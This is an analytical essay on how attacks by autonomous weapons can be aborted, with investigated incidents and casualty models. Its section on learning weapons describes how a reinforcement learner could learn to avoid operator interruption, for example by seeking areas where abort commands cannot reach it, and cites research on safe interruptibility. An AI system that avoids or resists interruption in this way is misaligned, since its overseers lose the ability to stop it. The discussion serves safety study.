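If a weapon mistakes a bus for a target, the passengers' safety depends on an abort, because faster retraining can at best prevent later mistakes. An abort can happen in three ways: an operator sends a command over a link, the weapon reaches a time or area limit that people set before launch, or its software cancels the attack because the recogniser's score is too low.

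### A command from the operator

Manufacturers of loitering munitions advertise the operator's ability to call off an attack. AeroVironment says operators of its Switchblade can wave off an attack in progress and then commit the weapon to the same target or another one. Israel Aerospace Industries makes a similar claim for the larger Harop. Cruise missiles leave more time to intervene. The Block IV version of the US Navy's Tomahawk has a two-way satellite link through which controllers can redirect it, and at roughly 880 kilometres an hour it needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres. Controllers who learn during that hour that families are sheltering in the target building can still redirect the missile.

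These claims describe what the equipment can do. They don't cover how often operators have called off an attack or how often the command arrived too late. For the command to save the bus, the video has to reach the operator and show her enough, she needs time to react, and her command has to reach the drone. The drone must then be able to turn away and have somewhere harmless to take its explosive charge.

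Jamming can break the link in either direction. Hills and buildings can also block the radio signal as a drone dives toward a road. The Bumblebee at Borysivka lost its link near the ground, when an abort would have mattered most. Some drones in Ukraine unroll an optical fibre behind them, which radio jamming can't affect, but the fibre can snag or break and it limits the drone's range. The link can also fail at the operator's end. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises this problem for the US Navy, which first sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group in October 2026.

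Designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. Suppose, for illustration, that jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones on their final approach. If the drones attack only while they receive a signal from the operator, those 60 attacks fail and the enemy has a reason to keep jamming. If they attack by default, jamming does not stop the 60 attacks, but nobody can call them off. Armies buy last-mile guidance largely because it lets an attack continue without a link. With some weapons, designers have left out any means of calling off the attack. Nobody can redirect or destroy the original version of the Storm Shadow cruise missile after launch, and the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antennas.

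### Seventeen seconds

In the Ukrainian trial of September 2026, a drone had to lock onto its target from at least 500 metres away. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in 16.7 seconds. The time an operator has for noticing a mistake and deciding to stop is much shorter:

t = d/v − t_video − t_command − t_turn

Here d is the distance at which the camera first shows the mistake, v is the drone's speed, and the other terms are the video delay, the command delay and the time the drone needs to steer clear.

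The distance d depends on the camera. If its view is 60 degrees wide and 1,280 pixels across, one pixel covers about 45 centimetres at 500 metres, so a ten-metre bus is 22 pixels long and a one-metre window is 2 pixels wide. If the operator needs 5 pixels per window to see that the vehicle is a bus, the drone has to come within 222 metres. Suppose also that the video and the command each take 0.3 seconds to arrive. If the drone must pass 15 metres to one side and accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second squared, the turn takes √(2 × 15/10), or about 1.7 seconds.

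| Event | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| The drone locks on at 500 metres | 16.7 |
| The camera can resolve the windows | 7.4 |
| The operator receives that image | 7.1 |
| Last moment to press the button | 2.0 |
| Last moment for the drone to start turning | 1.7 |

She has 5.1 of the 17 seconds. At 60 metres a second she would have 1.4, because the delays and the turn would take as long as before. These assumptions are fairly generous, since the bus is standing still and the link works, but she still would not see the children in time. A head 20 centimetres wide does not cover 5 pixels until the weapon is 44 metres away, 1.5 seconds before impact, which is too late to turn. A lens with five times the magnification would show the same detail at 222 metres, but with a much narrower view.

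Five seconds may be enough for an alert operator to call off a strike if she is watching one drone and expects mistakes. If she supervises thirty and looks at each for two seconds, she sees each drone only once a minute, and it can lock on and strike between looks. She may also trust the software's output too much, a tendency called automation bias, which Hehir (2026) warns of in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece in favour of binding rules.

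People can also be slow to react when their own side is in danger. In November 2013, a drone with a malfunctioning control system flew into the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off California, lightly injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. According to Claims Journal (2014), the Navy's report faulted the captain and three crew members for not doing enough to stop the drone, and found that the control tower ashore had reacted slowly.

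### Limits set before launch

A limit on search time or area needs no link to the operator, so jamming that link doesn't disable it. The drone keeps time and estimates its position, and a simple program ends the search when the time runs out or the drone reaches the boundary. Testers can check the limit without knowing anything about the recogniser. The Harpy's preset search area is a limit of this kind.

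Inside the limits, however, the weapon can still attack the wrong object. The expected number of wrong attacks is roughly

civilian vehicles per hour × hours of search × share attacked by mistake

At the earlier example's 5% error rate, a half-hour search of a road with 12 vehicles an hour leads to an expected 0.3 wrong attacks. Cutting the search to ten minutes lowers that to 0.1. On a market day with 120 vehicles an hour, the half-hour search would lead to an expected 3 wrong attacks, if the drone had enough charges. A time limit reduces the danger in proportion, but the planners still have to know what uses the road.

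The boundary also depends on navigation. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite signals, or snow changes the terrain it compares with its stored photographs, the drone can miscalculate its position and treat a village street as part of the area where it is allowed to attack. The limits also stay fixed after launch, so if a convoy of refugees enters the area five minutes later, the drone can still attack there until the time the planners chose.

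### The drone boat at Channel Islands Harbor

A US Navy test in California shows how commands and preset rules can fail together. On 23 June 2025, a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of a marina. The support boat's captain went into the water but declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the incident. A Navy spokesperson said an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine, but did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

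Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The drone was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) running autonomy software from the defence company L3Harris. The crews were supposed to leave it off until the boats were well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. Once active, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object. The drone sped off with the towline still attached, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and overturned it, then headed back towards it at speed. The captain had no way to take control. Another captain steered his own boat between the man in the water and the drone, and a third boat pulled him out.

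If the towline was shorter than 80 metres, the drone would have broken its distance rule wherever it went. This might explain the swerving, in which case the rule, which was meant to prevent collisions, would have contributed to this one. This explanation is an inference, not a finding of the investigation.

Hehir writes that the drone was out of human control for only three minutes. In Manson's account, three minutes is the time until the captain's rescue, so the drone may have been out of control for longer.

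Software failures may have contributed to the accident along with the operator's mistake. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report carried by TRT World, describes a second accident a few weeks later, in which one drone boat ran into another that had stalled. An anonymous person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. This explanation comes from a single source, but it is plausible because different companies had built the boat and the software. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. L3Harris said that the operator who made the mistake was not its employee and that it stood behind its product.

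After the first accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Both changes make a false start less likely, but neither can stop a boat that has already started.

The drone was unarmed, and nothing suggests it was learning. The captain escaped serious injury because two other crews were close enough to help, but nobody would be that close on a road behind the front. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned ship while another GARC filmed the hit to assess the damage.

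### A threshold on the confidence score

If the link is down and the bus is inside the permitted area, only the weapon's own software can end the attack. Some missiles can already do this. Near its target, the Storm Shadow compares its camera image with a stored one, and if they don't match, it can fly to a crash point that planners chose beforehand. A recogniser could similarly break off the attack whenever the score falls below 0.80.

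The rule works only if low scores go with mistakes. Engineers call a model calibrated if its scores match the true frequencies, so that for every score p,

P(target | score = p) = p

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In a network with a yes-or-no output, the score is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a weighted sum of the features the network has detected. The bus that scored 0.91 has a z of 2.3. An odder vehicle with twice as much of whatever made the bus resemble a truck would have a z of 4.6 and a score of 0.99. The formula doesn't measure whether the training data included anything like the object, so an unfamiliar object can score higher than an ordinary truck.

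The Air Force's experimental targeting program of 2021 is an extreme measured case of overconfidence. It assigned its detections 90% confidence, but only 25% were correct. If it had been well calibrated, 10 of every 100 detections at that confidence would have been wrong, instead of 75.

A common correction is to divide z by a number T, the temperature, which engineers choose so that the scores match the true frequencies on a set of test images. With T = 2, the bus's score falls from 0.91 to 0.76 and the drone does not attack it. But a truck's score also falls, from 0.90 to 0.75, so the drone does not attack the truck either. Dividing by T never changes the order of the scores, and here it has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.94. The chosen T may also be wrong for a road that looks different from the test images.

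The camera takes about 500 pictures during the 17-second approach, but repeated checks may add very little to the first. They are far from independent, because the luggage is under the same tarpaulin in every picture and the same network scores them all. If ten checks were independent and each had a 20% chance of scoring the bus below the threshold, all ten would miss the error in only 11% of attacks.

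Refusing to classify works better when the refusal is based on something other than the score, as with the rules that Ngu and colleagues added to their simulated drone's detector. Their precision and recall figures for the clear-weather detector in the hardest weather imply that, for every 1,000 real objects, it made about 140 correct detections and 735 false ones without the rules, and about 130 correct and 111 false with them. The rules removed 85% of the false detections and only about 10 correct ones. This is a large improvement, but 111 false detections remained, and the rules did not help every detector.

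A designer could also add a second network, trained on different images, and require both to give the same answer. If neither set of images contains a bus with luggage on its roof, both networks may well give the same wrong answer when shown one.

### What a learning weapon takes from an abort

For a weapon that learns, an abort can also affect later missions, because the weapon may learn to avoid or seek interruptions by its operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) sets out a theory of how to prevent this in reinforcement-learning systems.

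Their first example is a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outside job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, which earns it nothing. Because the robot counts these interruptions as part of the job, an outside job is worth only 0.5 to it on average, and it learns to stay indoors, which nobody wanted.

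A second example shows why a learner might avoid a place where it can be interrupted. The learner can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to another place and earn 1 at every step. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Suppose an operator interrupts the learner at least half the time in the other place, forcing an action that earns 0. Moving is then worth at most 1.75, which is less than staying is worth. A learner that takes the interruptions into account therefore does best by staying where it is, because nobody interrupts it there.

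If a drone earned a reward of 1 for every completed strike and nothing for an aborted one, it could learn to avoid parts of the front with good radio reception, because abort commands would get through there and lower its average reward. Its software wouldn't need any representation of the operator or an abort button. No public evidence shows that a weapon has learned to do this.

Whether the bias appears depends on the learning rule. Many programs keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. Two classic rules move that estimate towards different values:

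Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken next)

When an operator forces a program's next action, the learning algorithm Sarsa includes the poor result in its estimate of the previous step, so that step looks worse. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available action, whether or not the program took it, so the interruption has no lasting effect on the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under stated conditions and that standard Sarsa is not. Their modified Sarsa removes the bias by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the program's own policy.

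The conditions are demanding. The number of situations must be finite, and the learner must be able to get from any one to any other. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate. The learner must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while gradually settling on the actions it rates best. A simulator can approximate these conditions, but a real drone can't, because it can't reach any other situation after it explodes and must not try attacking a school bus even once.

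If the button always worked, the learner might never explore what lies beyond the point of interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore lets the learner ignore the button some of the time, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one schedule that meets the conditions, with its constant set to 1, the learner ignores 10% of presses after 100 visits to a situation and 1% after 10,000. They leave open whether the button could become reliable sooner. No armed force should accept an unreliable button in a live weapon, and US policy calls for a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Training in a simulator and then freezing the learned policy avoids the problem, because an abort cannot change a fixed policy.

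Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner, which no real computer could run, in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. MIRI, the research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, called the work a new angle on corrigibility, the wider problem of building systems that accept correction, in its announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

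Later work extended the idea and found more limits. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and are common in robotics, are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes helps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers groups of learners, such as a drone swarm, where aborting one drone's mission changes what the others experience. It found that conditions that make interruption safe when each learner takes account of the others' actions can fail when each learns separately, unless the learners can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

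Interruptions that the learner can foresee are still a problem. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, to future work. A weapon's time limit is a scheduled interruption. Earlier in its flight, the weapon might save its last charge for a better target. A minute before the limit, saving the charge gains it no reward, so it could learn to attack objects that may not be valid targets unless the reward includes a large enough penalty for wrong strikes.

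The proofs also assume that the designers chose the right reward and that the interruptions are unrelated to the task. Interruptions for rain in the warehouse example meet the second assumption, but an operator who aborts an attack on a bus usually does so because the weapon has misjudged the target. A safely interruptible drone would let her stop that attack, then attack the next identical bus as if nothing had happened. To prevent the second attack, somebody has to record the abort as a label, "not a target", and train the recogniser on it.

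Engineers face the same choice when they retrain the weapon between missions and must decide what to do with recordings of aborted attacks. If they count these as failed missions, the next version may learn to avoid being stopped. If they leave them out, Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, the training data would no longer include the buses that operators spared, but it would still include the buses that the weapon destroyed, many of them labelled "military truck".

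## Four investigated incidents

No public investigation describes a weapon that learned during a mission, so there is no direct record of how such a weapon fails in war. The nearest evidence comes from attacks in which people relied on automated equipment, or let it choose the target, and investigators later worked out what went wrong.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) suggests comparing such cases by their "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and how long the correction takes. Scharre considers a person who must approve each engagement a natural fail-safe, because she can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong objects until it runs out of ammunition. The crew of the USS Vincennes had to approve their own shot, but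 it still killed 290 people.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing everyone aboard.

The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks into one picture and can fire by itself in some modes. That day the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily in a civil air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had told Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress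 and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted the crew's reading of the data.

Aegis tracked the aircraft's position, speed and altitude but did not determine its type. A crew member labeled it an F-14 after picking up a military identification signal. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still pointed there after the airliner had left.

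The displays made the mistake easier because they showed altitude as a number, and an operator had to compare successive numbers in the middle of a battle to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Later analysts found another possible cause of the false report. When Aegis merged its own track of the airliner with one from a nearby frigate, the airliner got a new track number, and the old number went to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data on the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. If this explanation is right, better training to handle stress would not have been enough, because the numbering itself was misleading.

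The crew had the information they needed and a little time to use it. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, long enough for someone to read the altitude twice. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, was watching the same aircraft and later said that he had not considered it a threat. The Vincennes sent radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

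The Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gun battle, but US officials acknowledged this only years later. Iran has maintained that the attack was deliberate. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

A recogniser trained on tracks with verified identities might well have rated this aircraft as civilian. But if the software had learned from the crew's decisions, it would have labelled a climbing aircraft with a civilian code as a fighter. The Pentagon first announced that the ship had shot down an F-14, then corrected the statement within hours. A system that updated itself immediately would have learned from the false announcement, while one that people retrained the following week would have had the right label.

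### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, but no one was killed. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

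This time the software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. They covered the many types that exist worldwide rather than only those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fit them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly when the battery queried it electronically, had probably failed. The battery also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic because some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

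The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A few more seconds of data could have corrected the classification under the same rules, so waiting was more important here than having a system that learns.

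In its January 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, in which people would react too slowly. But Iraq fired only about nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A classifier that labelled every object a friendly aircraft would have been right 99.98% of the time but would have let every missile through, so designers of such systems accept some false alarms.

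The F/A-18 case also involved the operating mode. *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, recounts that the unit kept its launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado incident. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, although in this account the officer had not quite decided to fire.

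Of the four incidents, this one offered the best conditions for learning. The victims were on the same side as the battery, so commanders soon knew exactly what it had hit, and ten days passed before the second fatal mistake. People could have tightened the criteria for anti-radiation missiles in that time, but this would not have saved the F/A-18, because the software had put it in a different category. A battery that adjusted itself from its own engagements would have had even less to learn from, with at most one wrong strike.

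### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Military Times reports that the building was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), 403 boys and girls attended the school.

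Early death tolls were higher than later ones. In March, UN News (2026) quoted the chair of a UN fact-finding mission as saying that the strike had killed more than 168 people, most of them girls. Human Rights Watch cited a figure of at least 175, which Iranian authorities had given to The New York Times. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that by September the same UN mission had counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and the local prosecutor put the toll at 156. ABC Color's November breakdown also adds up to 156: 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. In September, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that there had still been no final accounting.

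The later breakdown also weakens an early reason for doubting the toll. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist asked what 65 boys were doing in a girls' school. The school taught both boys and girls, and ABC Color reported 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils. The journalist also said the school was for the children of Guard personnel and suggested that Iran was using civilians as shields. Even if the pupils' parents were officers, the school would still be a civilian building, and Human Rights Watch found that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near its grounds.

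#### An entry that nobody corrected

The most detailed account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. US intelligence had listed the site years earlier as a military compound. Satellite images show separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

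The old entry then went into the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command uses to plan strikes, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. With Maven, work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took several minutes. Some personnel at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated information, but the officials could not say why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

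Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who compile and check target lists. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told him that the US military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list for years. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the missile had "almost definitely" flown to coordinates people had given it. He had no inside knowledge of the attack, but his explanation fits the other accounts.

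These accounts agree that people made the false entry and failed to correct it, and nothing suggests that a recogniser mistook children for soldiers. They differ over how much the software weakened the checks that might have caught the entry. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, so his sources may not have known that staff were counting on Maven to spot old data. The role of the language model inside Maven is also unclear. Albergotti describes it as a tool that scans and summarises documents, while Military Times says it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications. A summary or ranking based on the false entry would have been wrong.

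A planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake, so the case against AI is mainly about speed and misplaced trust. The evidence comes largely from anonymous officials whose own organisation shares the blame. The case is still fairly convincing, because these officials blame their colleagues' trust in the software when it would have been more convenient to blame a faulty product.

Albergotti also argues that more AI could have prevented the attack, since an internet search would have found the school and software can compare old and new satellite images. He reports that reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request such a comparison if they notice an anomaly. This procedure can miss changes because the software runs only after a person suspects one, and a reviewer with an old image had little reason to suspect anything.

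#### The time to check a thousand targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a proper check of the civilian surroundings took 30 minutes per target (an invented figure), 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work. In the two days before the war, ten people working 12 hours a day could have checked 480 targets, and one person could have checked 48.

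The staff cuts left Central Command's civilian-harm team with one person. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have identified the school. But a small team could have started with sites like this one, where a building beside a military compound had its own street entrance.

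The controllers may have been able to abort the strike even after launch. Recent versions of the Tomahawk accept new instructions in flight, and Human Rights Watch points out that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But the controllers had no reason to abort, because the information that would have stopped them was in another database and on the school's website. A photo caption in Fox News' report mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that is correct, news of the first impact could in theory have stopped the second missile, but it would have had to get from Minab to the controllers within those 40 minutes. Bloomberg's sources say only that some Pentagon personnel knew of US responsibility "within hours".

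#### Findings without a published report

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, told the House of Representatives in May that the inquiry had linked the impact to an American attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that, according to officials, the main report had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it until after the elections. ABC Color reported that the main report was still unpublished in late November, so there are no final US findings that anyone outside the government can check.

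The UN mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding that the United States "acted wilfully", with recklessness as the mental element. This means the mission concluded that US forces meant to hit the building and were reckless about what it was. That conclusion did not require finding that they knew it was a school. The mission considered the attack a war crime. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

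Learning from the strike's immediate result would have done harm. The missiles hit the building at the planned coordinates, so an automatic damage assessment could have recorded a complete success. Software that learned from this record would have given more weight to old database entries. It would have needed a label identifying what the building was used for.

After the attack, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for facts that would disqualify it. One unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but the claim includes no number of missed or false warnings, so it is not yet clear how well the function works. This is correction between missions, but it required people to know what had gone wrong and build a new check. Ordinary retraining on more strikes would not have supplied one.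 If staff now expect the function to find every outdated entry, it could also encourage the same misplaced trust.

### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One flew into the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Hindustan Times names the three who died of their injuries as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Its report and those by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 and Digital Trends all summarise a New York Times investigation of 24 August, so they do not independently confirm one another.

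The drone survived in better condition than Ukrainian investigators expected, and they could read its computer because it was unencrypted. They found cameras but no antenna for a link to an operator. ČT24 reports that the targets in the code included civilian objects such as fuel tanks and petrol stations.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that the drone flew without a pilot, since an operator needs some way to send commands. The investigators' conclusion that it chose its own target is somewhat weaker. A drone with a recogniser can still fly to fixed coordinates, and the code shows what the software could attack, not what it selected on that flight. But a recogniser with a list of targets would be of little use on a drone that was only following coordinates, so the investigators' conclusion is the more plausible one.

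The propane tanks at the station are only the "most likely" target. To confirm this, investigators would need a log of the camera images, the scores and the object the software selected in the last seconds, but none of the three accounts mentions one. The drone may have missed because the guidance failed after the recogniser correctly selected the tanks, or because the recogniser mistook part of the apartment building for a tank. Wind or damage from air defences could also have pushed the drone off course.

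Several experts described the weapon as experimental. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told The New York Times that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Other drones may have done the same without leaving any readable evidence. ČT24 reports that Ukrainian experts have since found several similar drones that killed nobody, but that these apparently worked with a human commander. The people who examined the evidence belong to one side in the war, and no outside body has published its own examination of the computer.

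Nobody could abort the attack by radio once the drone was in the air, so people's last chance to prevent the deaths was before launch, when they chose a petrol station in a city as the destination and loaded a list of civilian objects as targets. They knew enough to expect civilians nearby. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed as many people or more.

Whether learning would have helped depends on why the drone missed. If its guidance failed, changing the recogniser would not have helped. If it mistook a wall for a propane tank, it had no second attack in which to correct the error, and without a communications link, it could not pass on what it had learned to the other drones. The Russian developers could still have learned of the miss from news reports and trained a new version, but they would presumably have trained it to hit propane tanks more reliably. Greater accuracy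 does not necessarily make a weapon safer when its target profile includes civilian objects, and in this case a burning tank near a shelter could have killed more people than the miss did.

### Comparing the causes

| Incident | Deaths | Main error | Who or what chose the target | Time available for a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | the crew misread correct data | the captain | under 4 minutes |
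| Patriot, 2003 | 3, in two shootdowns | software classified aircraft as missiles | software and crew | about 1 minute for the Tornado |
| Minab, 2026 | 156 or 157 in later counts, at least 168 in early ones | nobody corrected an old database entry | planners and commanders | years |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | 3 | unknown; the drone missed its likely target | software, according to investigators | none after launch |

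People took part in the decisions behind both mass-casualty incidents, while the drone that chose its own target killed three people. In Scharre's terms, the surroundings and the size of the weapon account for most of this difference in harm, so it doesn't show that autonomous weapons are safer. The Vincennes hit a full airliner and the Tomahawks hit a school during lessons, whereas the drone was small and could attack only once. A Tomahawk that had the drone's software and missed in the same way would probably have killed far more than three people in that apartment building.

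The number of attacks matters too. Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets in a single day, and nobody has published how many attacks fully autonomous drones have made. Suppose that one attack in 1,000 causes mass casualties, whoever or whatever chooses the target, and that such drones have made 50 attacks. The chance that at least one of the 50 has caused mass casualties is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

so a record without any would be the normal result even if these weapons were exactly as dangerous as the others. The four cases are also a selection. They are well known because the victims were numerous or allied, or because the technology was new, and they say nothing about how often an operator looked at a screen and called off a mistaken attack.

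These incidents show how a person's approval can fail as a safeguard. Rogers relied on what his crew told him about the screen. The Patriot crew had the software's classification and no reply from the aircraft's transponder. The reviewers in the Minab case apparently had the same outdated information as the planners. In each case, the person who approved the attack had little or no separate evidence about the target, although such evidence existed. In two of the cases it was readily available, since a frigate was tracking the airliner and the school had a website. Another approver with the same screen or database would have changed very little.

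More time alone would not have been enough either. The Patriot crew needed perhaps a few more seconds, but US intelligence had years to correct the entry for Minab. The analyst had done the difficult part by noticing the changes in 2019, but the finding never reached the people choosing targets. By the definition used here, the attack was controllable for years, at least by the organisation as a whole, even if not by the person who launched the missiles.

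Three of the incidents had causes that a recogniser could not have corrected by learning. The remedies for the Vincennes were a clearer display and consistent track numbers, and the remedy for Minab was a connection between two databases. In Zaporizhzhia, people had put civilian objects on the target list. Only the Patriot's classification rules resemble the recogniser that mistakes a bus for a truck. Even there, people on the ground could make the useful correction because they had confirmed identities and knew which missiles Iraq had, information that a battery alone in the desert lacked.

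## Models of how one error becomes many deaths

In the four investigated incidents, no error was repeated dozens of times. The Vincennes fired on one airliner, and people could halt the Patriot batteries after each shootdown. In a large fleet of autonomous drones, a fault could affect many attacks before anyone noticed it. There is no public record of this, so the evidence for the danger is arguments, arithmetic and comparisons with other hazardous technology.

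### The damage before anyone can step in

Scharre illustrates his argument about damage potential with four weapons that attack radars. He assumes all four have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and has far more opportunities, but it can attack only once. The last two are hypothetical drones, each with several missiles. One needs a person's approval for each shot, while the other could fire all its missiles at wrong targets.

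The seeker is equally bad in all four cases. The harm differs because of the search time, the area, the ammunition and the delay before a person can intervene. Scharre adds the number of weapons of the same type in operation, since they probably share any software flaw. He gives no formula, but a rough one would be

deaths ≈ N × min(rT, m) × h

where N is the number of weapons with the fault, r is the number of wrong attacks each makes per hour, T is the number of hours before people stop them, m is the number of attacks each has ammunition for, and h is the number of deaths per wrong attack. The term "min" takes the smaller of the two values in brackets.

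Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one that a person controls, but he is concerned about how much damage a failure can do. A person who decides on each attack can sometimes prevent even the first mistake. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a missile towards a reported radar site in Serbia when the outline of a church steeple appeared on the screen. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church but no radar that anyone could positively identify.

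### A hundred drones and one scene

Suppose 100 drones each have a 1% chance of misjudging what they see and attacking civilians. On average, one of them will do so. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly k drones err is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

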